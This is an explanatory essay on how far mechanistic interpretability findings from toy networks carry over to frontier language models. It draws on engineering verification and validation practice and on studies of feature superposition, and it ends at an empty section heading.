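# How far toy-model evidence about neural network mechanisms transfers to frontier models

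## Toy networks, frontier models and what it means for a finding to transfer

Mechanistic interpretability studies how neural networks compute their outputs by examining their internal parts as well as their answers. Much of its evidence comes from toy models, in which the network, the dataset or both are made far simpler than those in practical use so that researchers can work out the mechanism fully. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, matter most in practice. Transfer means applying a finding from one network to another in which nobody has checked it. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain that if similar internal structures form in different networks, lessons from toy and small models may carry over to the largest ones. Otherwise, researchers will have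 to analyze each network separately for each task.

### How a transformer works

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. It starts by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the text. The length of that list is the network's width, or m for short. Each layer then adds something to every token's vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer as two additions:

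h′ = h + Attn(h), followed by h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the vectors that enter the layer, Attn for the combined output of its attention heads, and MLP for the output of its multi-layer perceptron. Every part only adds to a running total, so the vector at any depth is the original vector plus the outputs of all earlier parts. Researchers can therefore ask how much a single head or MLP added to a given prediction.

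Attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the vector at the querying position. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that usually expands it, applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to width m. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into next-token probabilities.

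The entries of all these matrices are the network's parameters. They start at random values determined by a number called the random seed. During training, the network predicts the next token across a large body of text, and an optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Two networks with the same design and training data but different seeds end up with different parameters. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, therefore identifies a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data together. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the third head of a layer to do the same job under another seed.

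### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on a given input. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in those activations, often as a direction. In an example from Rai and colleagues, a language model may represent the features "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" on the token "dog". Features do not correspond one-to-one with neurons, the individual entries of an MLP's expanded vector. Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, and one proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

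A circuit is a set of connected network parts that carry out a task. Rai and colleagues illustrate this with a toy language model given the text "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", in which the surname is split into three tokens. One attention head records that "urs" followed "D". When "D" appears again, another head uses that record to raise the probability that "urs" comes next.

A mechanism claim is a statement about which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour, and how. Finding information in the network's activations cannot establish such a claim, because the network may never use that information. Researchers therefore rely on causal interventions, in which they change or remove an internal activation and see how the output changes. In a well-known example, researchers studied a transformer trained on Othello games made of randomly chosen legal moves. When they edited its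 activations to encode a different board, it produced moves that were legal on that board, even for boards that legal play could never reach. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda describes the experiment in a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022). Nanda later found that the network represents each square as "my colour" or "opponent's colour", whereas the researchers had looked for black or white, which explains why simple linear readouts of the board had failed. However, Barez and colleagues warn that changing a behaviour through an intervention is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism precisely, and other pathways may contribute to the same output.

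A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a list of strengths z, most of them zero, and its decoder D rebuilds an approximation of h from that list. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the squared term measures the reconstruction error, the other term adds up the sizes of the strengths and so favours using few directions, and λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. An SAE might rewrite the vector for "dog" as a certain amount of an "animal" direction plus a certain amount of a "pet" direction, with thousands of others at zero. The labels come afterwards, when people or automated systems inspect the inputs on which a direction is most active.

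### Simple and complex networks, simple and complex data

The term "toy model" comes from physics. The simplest Ising model of a magnet includes only interactions between neighbouring atoms, yet it reproduces the abrupt loss of magnetism at a critical temperature. In *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026), Ziming Liu points out that physicists cannot redesign nature, whereas AI researchers control the data as well as the network. The data and the network can each be simple or complex, which gives four regimes.

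In their main experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a simple network to compress a list of n numbers into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then recover the original list. Each number in the list stands for a feature. It is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. In one version, n was 20 and m was 5.

Liu's example of a complex network on simple data is Zeyuan Zhu's *Physics of LLMs*, which studies real language models on carefully controlled tasks. The Othello transformer is a more modest example.

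Liu's example of a simple network applied to complex data comes from ordinary scientific practice. If a network with a built-in symmetry fits the observations well, scientists infer that the observations probably have that symmetry. The nearest equivalent in interpretability is a small network trained on natural text, such as the Pythia models that Trott examined, which have 14 million to 410 million parameters and were each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

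Mainstream AI, including every frontier model, combines complex networks with complex data. Interpretability researchers now study such systems too. Barez and colleagues date the use of sparse autoencoders on networks with billions of parameters to about mid-2024.

Liu counts everything outside the complex-complex regime as a toy. This definition is broad enough to cover both a network that compresses twenty numbers into five and a 410-million-parameter transformer trained on English text, which is much closer to a commercial product. Liu treats simplicity as a matter of degree along several dimensions and recommends moving from a toy model to a real one by making one change at a time. Which side the researchers simplified, and by how much, matters more for judging a transfer than whether the label "toy" applies.

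### What toys offer and what they leave out

The main attraction of toy networks is that the ground truth is known. Nobody has a list of the features a real language model represents, so a researcher who claims to have found them has nothing to check the claim against. Elhage and colleagues give this as their reason for using synthetic data.

Toy models also give researchers full access. Mechanistic work requires reading and changing activations, which outsiders often cannot do with deployed models. In the smallest toy models, researchers can even replace experiments with algebra. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the expected loss exactly for a version with two features, one dimension and no bias terms, and found a type of solution that the original team had not noticed.

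Toy experiments are also easy to repeat. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, independently reproduced parts of the superposition paper from an early draft, which makes a coding error an unlikely explanation of the result. The Redwood group also found that the boundaries between the toy model's regimes looked quite different under different activation functions, so the details of the result depend on a design choice. Neither finding bears directly on language models, and Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

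Toy networks are very different from frontier models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as the strongest public model in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also lead the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI.

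*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large Chinese models, lists 61 layers, a width of 7,168 and 1.6 trillion parameters for the larger version, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. That is about thirteen billion times as many parameters as the toy with 20 features and 5 dimensions, which has one hidden layer and 120 parameters. Depth adds another difficulty because later layers operate on what earlier layers have written. A circuit can therefore extend across dozens of layers, and several mechanisms can produce the same output.

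Toy and frontier models differ in training as much as in size. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the full training process for a much smaller model, with 16 billion parameters. Its developers first trained it on 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. Later stages, known as post-training, included supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example answers), direct preference optimization (adjustment towards the preferred answer in each pair) and reinforcement learning (reward for outputs that score well). A typical toy model has no post-training, so any mechanism found in it was learned under a single training objective, whereas a frontier model is trained on several in succession.

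A toy network also usually performs only one task, so all its capacity can go to that task. Instella-MoE was tested with one set of parameters on instruction-following, reasoning, mathematics, coding and chat. A mechanism that is optimal for a network with one task may be an inefficient use of capacity in a network that has to share its parameters among many.

### Four kinds of finding that may transfer

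Toy studies can find that a mechanism exists, that a quantity follows a numerical law, that a particular cause produces a mechanism, or that a research tool gives reliable results. One of these findings might hold in a frontier model while another does not, and each needs different evidence.

To show that a mechanism exists in a larger network, researchers have to find it there and intervene on it. They also need a standard for calling two mechanisms the same. Trott proposes five: the parts perform the same function, sit at similar depths, appear at similar points in training, connect to other parts in similar ways, or occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights. Trott tested depth and timing on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. Strong attention to the previous token tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps,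 or roughly 2 billion tokens, and a single curve accounted for 95% of the variation across all seeds and sizes. The heads' positions varied much more. Within this family of networks, a claim about when such heads form would therefore have transferred much more reliably than a claim about where they sit. The timing result still concerns only attention patterns, which Trott regards as necessary but insufficient evidence of what a head does.

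Barez and colleagues draw a related distinction between weak universality, where networks converge on the same algorithm but may encode it differently, and strong universality, where their internal representations also converge. They find better support for the weak version. If they are right, a researcher may reasonably expect to find a known algorithm in a new network, but should expect to search again for the directions that encode it.

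Testing a numerical law requires measurements over a range of model sizes, preferably including some not used to fit the formula. For example, a toy model might predict how fast a language model's error falls as its width grows. Matching numbers do not prove a shared mechanism, since different processes can produce the same curve. Networks that share a mechanism can also differ in their numbers. In Trott's data, the larger networks developed previous-token attention earlier, more steeply and to a higher peak than the smaller ones, so figures from the 14-million-parameter network alone would have been wrong for the 410-million-parameter one.

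Explanations are harder to transfer. Liu reports a common criticism of toy models, that even when a result holds in a real model, it may hold "for entirely different reasons". For example, superposition produces neurons that respond to several unrelated features in toy models, and such neurons are widespread in language models, but superposition may not be the cause there. As Barez and colleagues note, Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that these neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. The right test of an explanation is to vary the supposed cause in the larger network, hold the rest fixed and see whether the effect follows. When the cause lies in the training data or the architecture, that means training the network again, which few groups can afford at frontier scale.

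Researchers can't check a tool's results on a real network against known features, as they can on a toy. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, built a dataset from sparse combinations of known features and found that a simple SAE recovered those features almost exactly. When they applied the same method to a small language model, the results were inconclusive, possibly because their SAEs were too small or undertrained. Their success on the artificial data shows that the method works when activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. Researchers have to use other means to test whether a language model's activations have that form, such as intervening on the directions that the SAE returns. Engineers who use computer simulations similarly check the code against problems with known solutions and, separately, check its predictions against the physical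 system.

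## How engineers judge a simulation outside its tested conditions

Engineers often use computer simulations to predict what a system will do in conditions where nobody has measured it. Over several decades, they have developed terms and procedures for deciding how far to trust those predictions. Researchers face a similar decision when they apply a finding from a toy network to a frontier model, so the engineers' terms are useful here.

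Engineers start with the quantity of interest, the specific measurable result they want to predict, such as the temperature at one point in a machine. *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (National Research Council, 2012) separates verification from validation for that quantity. Verification determines how accurately the computer solves the model's equations. Validation determines how accurately the model represents the real system, by comparing its predictions with observations. A program can solve the wrong equations perfectly, so a verified program can still fail validation. Engineers calibrate a model by adjusting its settings until it fits a set of observations, so those observations can no longer serve as independent tests.

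### A wind tunnel that must stay above 80 K

*A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing* (Roy and Oberkampf, 2011) works through a complete example involving a hypersonic wind tunnel. The tunnel forces air through a narrow throat into a widening nozzle, and the air reaches about eight times the speed of sound in the test section. The air cools as it expands, and below 80 K it can condense, which spoils the flow and can damage the objects under test. The engineers therefore want 95% confidence that the air temperature at the start of the test section will be at least 80 K.

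The simulation treats the air as a frictionless gas moving in one dimension through a channel of varying width. The air starts at 1,200 K and 20 megapascals, about 200 times atmospheric pressure. A single run gives a temperature of 85.3 K, a margin of about 5 K. Roy and Oberkampf then examine how much of this margin remains once they account for each source of uncertainty.

Two of the inputs are uncertain, in different ways. The starting temperature varies randomly from run to run, with a standard deviation of 40 K. The width of the flow is uncertain because nobody knows whether the boundary layer, the slow-moving air along the tunnel walls, is smooth (laminar) or turbulent. The test section has an effective radius of 0.14 m if the layer is laminar and 0.13 m if it is turbulent, because a turbulent layer is thicker. Roy and Oberkampf give the starting temperature a probability distribution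 but treat the radius as an interval, since they have no reason to think one value in it is more likely than another. They ran the simulation for ten radii, with 100 random starting temperatures at each. The result is a band of probability curves, one for each radius.

Before these runs, Roy and Oberkampf checked the code against a case with an exact solution. They then solved the tunnel equations on grids of 128, 256 and 512 cells, which gave 85.307, 85.824 and 85.954 K. The second refinement changed the answer about a quarter as much as the first, as theory predicts for this method, so they could estimate that an infinitely fine grid would give 85.998 K. The coarsest grid, which they used for all other runs, was therefore off by about 0.69 K. They multiplied this error by a safety factor of 1.25 to get a numerical uncertainty of 0.86 K. This verification required no measurements from a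 real tunnel.

### From three tested pressures to an untested one

The example has validation tests at 7, 10 and 12 MPa. These pressures make up the validation domain, the conditions under which engineers have compared the model's predictions with observations. The application domain is the conditions under which they intend to use the model, here 20 MPa. A prediction outside the validation domain is an extrapolation. The measurements are synthetic. Roy and Oberkampf generated them by adding an assumed bias and random errors to their own model's output, so the example illustrates a method but provides no evidence of how accurate any real simulation is.

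At each test pressure there are two distributions to compare. Let F(x) be the fraction of predicted temperatures at or below x, and S(x) the corresponding fraction of measured temperatures. The area between the two curves is

d = ∫ |F(x) − S(x)| dx

and its unit is the kelvin, like that of the temperature itself. If the measured curve had the same shape as the predicted one but lay 3 K to the left, d would be exactly 3 K. Differences in spread also add to the area, whereas a comparison of averages would miss them. At 10 MPa the ten measurements run from 78.5 to 86.4 K and average 82.4 K, about 2.9 K colder than the simulation's 85.3 K, and d comes to 2.89 K. It is 3.1 K at 7 MPa and 2.8 K at 12 MPa.

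Roy and Oberkampf attribute this mismatch to model-form uncertainty, which comes from a model's assumptions and omissions and not from its input values. To estimate it at 20 MPa, they fitted a straight line to the three values of d. The line falls gently with pressure and reaches 2.30 K at 20 MPa. They then calculated a 95% prediction interval around that value, whose half-width is

t · s · √(1 + 1/N + (p − p̄)² / Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

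Here p is the pressure of interest, pᵢ are the test pressures, p̄ is their average, N is the number of tests (three), s is the scatter of the points around the line (0.024 K) and t is a multiplier that depends on the amount of data. With only three points, t is 12.71. The last term under the root grows with the square of the distance from the average test pressure. It rises from zero at that average, 9.7 MPa, to about 8.4 at 20 MPa, which increases the half-width from 0.36 K to 0.97 K. Roy and Oberkampf take the upper end of the interval, 2.30 + 0.97 = 3.27 K, as the model-form uncertainty.

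Finally, they widened the band of probability curves by 3.27 K and a further 0.86 K on each side. They concluded, with 95% confidence, that the chance of the air falling below 80 K is between zero and 25%. The tunnel therefore misses its requirement, and they recommended a higher starting temperature.

Roy and Oberkampf prefer to leave the model unchanged and report such a mismatch as added uncertainty. Engineers have often instead ignored the mismatch outside the tested conditions or calibrated the model until it fit the tests. Recalibration would have made this simulation match the measurements at all three pressures, and a decision-maker would have had no sign that it was originally about 3 K too warm.

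### What the regression leaves out

The fitted line gives a smaller error at 20 MPa than at any tested pressure. That would be reasonable if the errors kept shrinking along the same straight line. The ±0.97 K interval allows only for scatter around that line, not for a change in the physics between 12 and 20 MPa.

Such a change is quite possible in this tunnel. The test pressures were low enough for Roy and Oberkampf to assume a laminar boundary layer, but at 20 MPa its state is unknown. More tests at low pressure would make the line more precise without adding information about turbulence. The calculation includes turbulence only because Roy and Oberkampf knew it could occur, simulated its effect separately and added the interval for the radius by hand. Forgetting it would not have hidden the danger of condensation, because turbulence narrows the channel, so the air expands less and stays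 warmer. But the three values of d, and the line through them, would have been the same even if turbulence had cooled the air.

The National Research Council's committee gives a simpler example, in which engineers have timed the fall of a basketball, a baseball and a bowling ball from heights of up to 60 m and want to predict how long a softball takes to fall 100 m. The height is an extrapolation, but whether the softball is also one depends on which properties are compared. Its radius and density lie between those of the other balls, so it is inside the validation domain on those two measures. It also differs in ways they omit, such as the smoothness of its surface, which affects air resistance. The committee considers it an open question how to adjust for such differences, and found no agreed mathematical framework for judging predictions of this kind. Neural networks present the same problem,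 because a new model may lie within the range of parameter counts and depths that researchers have studied and still differ in its training data or post-training.

Extrapolation can succeed when the new system is close to the old one. In one case the committee describes, engineers simulated the load on a car's suspension as it hit a pothole, and measured the simulation's error by driving a real vehicle over the test track seven times. They assumed the simulation would have the same proportional error for a new type of vehicle, and corrected its predictions accordingly. When they later drove the new vehicle over the track, the corrected predictions were considerably more accurate than the simulation alone. But the two vehicles were similar enough to share a basic computer representation, and the engineers were predicting the same load on the same track.

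Evidence from a more distant system is harder to use. Engineers often arrange their tests in a validation hierarchy, which runs from simple parts to the complete system, and compare predictions with observations at each level. In the wind-tunnel example, all the tests concern the complete tunnel at the same temperature, and only the pressure changes. Roy and Oberkampf acknowledge that their method does not cover cases where most or all of the data come from distantly related systems, such as those on the lower levels of a hierarchy. It also does not cover cases where engineers have measured something other than the quantity of interest. Both limits usually apply to toy networks. They are far simpler than a frontier model, and the quantities researchers measure in them, such as the angle between two feature directions, are seldom the ones anyone needs to predict. A regression like the one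 in the wind-tunnel example therefore cannot produce an error bar for a frontier model from toy-network results alone.

### When knowledge of the cause supports an extrapolation

Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014), in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, address the harder cases in which engineers have no observations of the quantity they need to predict. They argue that agreement with existing data can never justify an extrapolation by itself, and that the justification has to come from the structure of the model.

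Most engineering models combine a highly reliable theory, such as the conservation of energy, with less reliable components that fill in what the theory leaves open. A simulation of a building under load, for example, combines the laws of mechanics with a formula for how the material responds to strain. The building may be larger than any that engineers have tested, while the strain and temperature at each point in it stay within the range of laboratory tests on the material. The prediction for the whole building is then an extrapolation, but the formula is used only within the range where engineers have tested it. Oliver and colleagues require that every less reliable component be used only within its tested range, and that the tests be sensitive to whatever the prediction depends on. A test that would give the same result whether or not the formula was correct does not support using it.

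They demonstrate the approach on a weight attached to a spring and a damper, a device that slows motion by friction in a fluid. Newton's second law gives

mẍ = −kx − cẋ

where m is the mass, x its position, ẋ its velocity, ẍ its acceleration, k the stiffness of the spring and c the strength of the damping. Newton's law is the reliable theory, and the assumption that c is constant is the doubtful component. In the simulated "real" system, c changes as the damper fluid warms up, but the imaginary modellers do not know this. They have position measurements for masses of 1 and 2 and want to predict the highest speed of a mass of 5.

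Oliver and colleagues consider three groups of modellers who have the same measurements but different background knowledge. The first group trusts the equation completely and fits k and c to the data for mass 1. The fit looks close, but several measurements are so improbable under the fitted model (about one in a million or less on the paper's measure) that random measurement error cannot explain the mismatch. The modellers have no other explanation for it, so they cannot say how large it will be at mass 5, and Oliver and colleagues reject the model's prediction for that mass.

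In the next case, the modellers know the damping formula is faulty but not why. They let c vary at random, enough to cover the measurements. Oliver and colleagues still refuse to extrapolate, because they can't infer the size of an unexplained error at larger masses from its size at small ones.

The last group uses the same equation and the same random variation in c, but has noticed that the damper gets warm when it moves. This suggests that c varies because friction heats the fluid, which changes the damping. A heavier mass loses energy more slowly, so it should heat the fluid less and c should vary less. If so, a prediction for mass 5 that uses the variation found at mass 1 will overstate the uncertainty, which is safer than understating it. The group tests this by refitting the model to the data for mass 2, and the standard deviation of c falls from about 0.041 to 0.023, as expected.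 The group then goes ahead with the prediction for mass 5, and the true highest speed lies well within the model's likely range.

The last two groups had the same equations and data, but only the group with a tested explanation was justified in extrapolating. Researchers who have measured a regularity across several small networks without knowing its cause are in the same position as the group without a tested explanation. They have a much better case for expecting the regularity in a frontier model if they also know why it occurs and have confirmed a further consequence of that explanation in larger networks.

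The demonstration is favourable to the method because its designers built the hidden system and supplied the right clue. Oliver and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, a component may depend on a variable that hardly matters in the simple tests at the bottom of the hierarchy but matters a great deal in the complete system. Only tests higher up can reveal that the variable was left out, and only if they measure quantities sensitive to it. If the system contains an unrecognised phenomenon that the tests do not register, the procedure gives no warning.

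### The objection that nobody can validate such models

In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue that no one can verify or validate a model of a natural system. Their main examples are models of groundwater and of proposed nuclear waste sites, which their developers had described to regulators as "validated".

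Their argument begins with the difference between closed and open systems. In a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, every component is fixed and known, so a statement can be proved true. Natural systems are open because modellers know the inputs only partly, measurements depend on further assumptions, and outside events can intervene. A model of such a system can be wrong even when an observation it implies occurs, just as someone who promises to stay at home if it rains may also stay at home in good weather. Different models can produce the same output, and two errors in a model can cancel each other out, often without anyone being able to detect it.

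Oreskes and colleagues also criticize calibration. Some hydrologists have suggested tuning a model to one part of the data and then testing it on the rest, but the second comparison typically fails and the modellers tune the model again. They call the final agreement "forced empirical adequacy". They support this criticism with post-audits, in which researchers return years later to compare a model's predictions with what happened. In a review of five post-audits, no model had predicted the future accurately, usually because the modellers had misunderstood the system or had not anticipated how conditions would change.

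Engineers reply that they judge a model's accuracy for a stated use and don't claim that the model is true. The National Research Council's committee agrees that calling a model "valid" without qualification gives people almost no information. It recommends statements such as "the quantity will be 5 ± 2, with probability 0.9", so that users can decide whether that accuracy is enough, demanding more where an error would do more harm. Oliver and colleagues point out that Newtonian mechanics is strictly false but still gives excellent predictions for most purposes. The committee adds that refusing to act until someone has proved a model correct can itself be a serious mistake, as with climate change.

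Part of this dispute is about what "validation" means. In ecology, Rykiel (1996) noted that some modellers consider validation essential and others impossible. Oreskes and colleagues accept that observations can support a model to some degree and are willing to call its fit good, fair or poor, while the engineers do not claim that validation proves a model.

Disagreement remains over predictions outside the tested conditions. The engineers' reply is convincing when there are plenty of observations for the stated use. The National Research Council reports that 90% of daily high temperatures in Norman, Oklahoma, fell within 6°F of the National Weather Service forecast, compared with 14°F for the guess that tomorrow will be like today. Anyone can see from these figures which method is better without knowing how either works. Extrapolations have no such record, and Roy and Oberkampf concede that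 beyond the validation conditions engineers can no longer assess a model's accuracy and can only estimate its uncertainty. The groundwater predictions that failed were extrapolations of this kind.

The problem of several models fitting the same data is more serious for claims about mechanisms. An engineer who needs only the temperature in the test section can accept a simulation that gets it right for the wrong reasons, at least within the tested range. A claim about which parts of a network produce a behaviour is false if other parts produce it, however well the outputs match. But networks are much easier to examine than groundwater. Once the parameters and input are fixed, the computation is a closed system, and anyone with full access can read every activation and repeat every intervention. The system becomes open again when the claim extends to future inputs or future models.

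### Applying the concepts to networks

*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) adapts these concepts to networks that scientists train to predict physical systems. Its example is a model of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. Scientists might verify the model on simplified ice sheets with known solutions, calibrate it to the speed of the glacier's surface, validate it against changes over the past decade in the line where the ice begins to float, and then use it to predict the glacier's mass in 2100. At each step, the processes involved become more complex and the supporting data scarcer.

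Jakeman and colleagues also warn against confusing cross-validation with validation. In machine learning, "cross-validation" means testing a model on held-out examples that resemble its training data. Engineers use "validation" to mean checking whether a model is good enough for a particular purpose, which may involve quite different conditions. Jakeman and colleagues report progress on extrapolation for hybrid models, which combine reliable physical equations with less reliable components, as Oliver and colleagues propose, but write that reliably estimating the error due to a model's structure still requires significant research when the model consists only of a trained network.

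They deal with a network's predictions about glaciers or aircraft, whereas mechanistic interpretability deals with researchers' predictions about the network itself, so the concepts have to be adapted again.

| Concept | In the wind-tunnel example | For a finding from a toy network |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of interest | Air temperature at the start of the test section | A measurable result in the larger network, such as the change in its output when researchers remove a particular attention head |
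| Verification | Comparing the code with an exact solution and refining the grid | Reproducing the toy result independently, or solving a small case exactly |
| Calibration | Tuning the simulation to fit the tests, which Roy and Oberkampf avoid | Choosing the toy's sparsity or activation function so that it behaves like a language model |
| Validation | Comparing predicted and measured temperatures | Predicting a result in a larger network and then measuring it, with causal interventions for mechanism claims |
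| Validation domain | 7 to 12 MPa, with a laminar boundary layer | The architectures, sizes, training data and training methods for which researchers have checked the finding |
| Application domain | 20 MPa, with the boundary layer in an unknown state | Frontier models after post-training, on the inputs that users send |
| Model-form uncertainty | 3.27 K, from assumptions and omissions in the equations | The unknown effect of what the toy leaves out, such as depth, natural data and competing tasks |
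| Validation hierarchy | None, since all the tests are on the complete tunnel | Toy networks, then small language models, then large open models, then frontier models |

Researchers can easily make the mistake described in the calibration row. If they adjust a toy network until it reproduces a pattern they have already seen in language models, the match is no longer evidence that the toy works the same way. They need to derive a further prediction from the toy network and test it on language models.

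Several of the engineers' tools have no good equivalent for networks. Pressure is a single number, so engineers can say that 20 MPa is 8 MPa beyond the last test. Nobody has a comparable scale for how far a network trained on artificial lists of numbers is from one trained on trillions of words and then refined with reinforcement learning. Researchers also lack the kind of reliable theory that Oliver and colleagues depend on. Researchers know the exact equations by which a transformer calculates its output from its parameters, but these equations hold for any parameter values, including random ones, so they do not determine which mechanism training will produce.

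The most important difference is that the wind-tunnel simulation describes one particular tunnel, whereas a toy network is a separate object from the frontier model, with its own training data, parameters and mechanism. The simulation's developers entered the tunnel's dimensions and the properties of air, so any error is an error in that description. Researchers can understand a toy network's mechanism completely, and a frontier model may still perform the same task in another way. The uncertainty is therefore about whether the two networks are alike, which studying the toy alone cannot settle.

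A toy network is closer to a scale model, such as a small aircraft in a wind tunnel, than to a computer simulation, because both are real objects that researchers can measure directly, and their behaviour does not depend on anyone's equations being correct. But aerodynamics has a theory of similarity that identifies which quantities must match before measurements on the small aircraft apply to the large one. One of these is the Reynolds number, which compares the effects of a fluid's momentum and its viscosity. Interpretability researchers have no established list of the properties that a toy network and a frontier model must share for findings about one to apply to the other.

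## Feature geometry in superposition: independent toy features and correlated real ones

Toy models gave interpretability researchers their clearest demonstration of superposition. From theirs, Elhage and colleagues concluded that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, and that training arranges the features' directions in regular geometric patterns. They expected superposition to carry over to real networks but considered it "much more uncertain" whether the geometry would. Later work has tested the geometry on realistic data, where features are correlated in ways that most of the original experiments left out.

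### Two features in one dimension

The toy network, known as an autoencoder, turns its n feature values, x, into m numbers, h, and then into a rebuilt list, x′, by computing

h = Wx, followed by x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, Wᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of n constants, the biases. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features, where Iᵢ is the importance that the researchers assign to feature i. For a single feature, the formula becomes

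x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the feature's own signal, and the sum is the interference from the other features. Each contributes in proportion to the dot product of its direction with Wᵢ, which is zero when the two directions are at right angles.

In the smallest case, the network stores two features in one dimension. With W = [1, −1] and no bias, h is x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only the first feature is active, with value 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0. If only the second is active, with the same value, then h is −0.8 and the outputs are 0 and 0.8. The outputs match the inputs in both cases. But if both features have the value 0.8, they cancel, and the network returns two zeros, as it would if neither feature were active.

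Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often both features are active. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through a version in which each feature independently equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network gets both features wrong when both are active, which happens with probability p², so its expected squared error is 2p². A network that stored one feature perfectly and always returned 0 for the other would have an expected squared error of p. Sharing the dimension is therefore better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.1, the expected error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without it.

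The result depends on the ReLU. At p = 0.1, the ReLU outputs explain 89% of the variance in each feature, and this share approaches 100% as the features become rarer. The best linear readout of h explains at most half, however rare the features are. Researchers often look for a feature by training a linear readout, called a linear probe, on a network's activations. A poor probe score does not show that the feature is absent.

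### Pairs, pentagons and sudden changes

The ReLU removes negative interference, so this interference causes no error when only one feature is active. A negative bias can also remove small positive interference, but it shrinks the true signal too. Training therefore favours directions that point away from one another. For example, three directions in a plane, 120° apart, have dot products of −1/2, so the network can reconstruct any one of the three features exactly when it is active alone. If all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero, and the network can't distinguish the input from one with no active features.

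Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were active on every input, the network represented the two most important at right angles and did not represent the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the four most important formed two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, all five formed a pentagon. Such changes can be abrupt. With two features in one dimension, the best solution jumped from representing one feature to representing both as the researchers varied sparsity and relative importance. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, and exact formulas for the loss of each solution also predicted a jump.

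They then trained a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured the share of a dimension that each feature received:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature in an antipodal pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The measured values clustered at a few fractions, including 1/2 for pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. This pattern of polytopes (polygons, solids and their higher-dimensional equivalents) seemed "too elegant to be true" to Elhage and colleagues, who suspected that it was partly peculiar to their toy model. Some support comes from Shi and colleagues, who report that a toy model with a quadratic loss tends to put its features in one large shared block, whereas the ReLU model forms small polytopes.

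In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied the same autoencoder with 10,000 features, of which about 50 were active on each input. In narrow networks, some features had directions of substantial length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, although all the features were statistically identical. The network always represented more features than it had dimensions, and the number represented grew smoothly with width until it included every feature. The loss from ignoring a feature is the same at any width, whereas the interference from storing it falls as the network widens. Balancing the two gives a critical width proportional to E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active. For 50 active features out of 10,000, this is about 265 times a constant of order one. When some features are more common than others, the critical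 width is larger because the rare ones are the last to gain a direction.

This theory describes systems much larger than the pentagons, but it still treats features as independent. Guo and colleagues considered only correlations that relate every pair of features in the same way.

### The same network on real text

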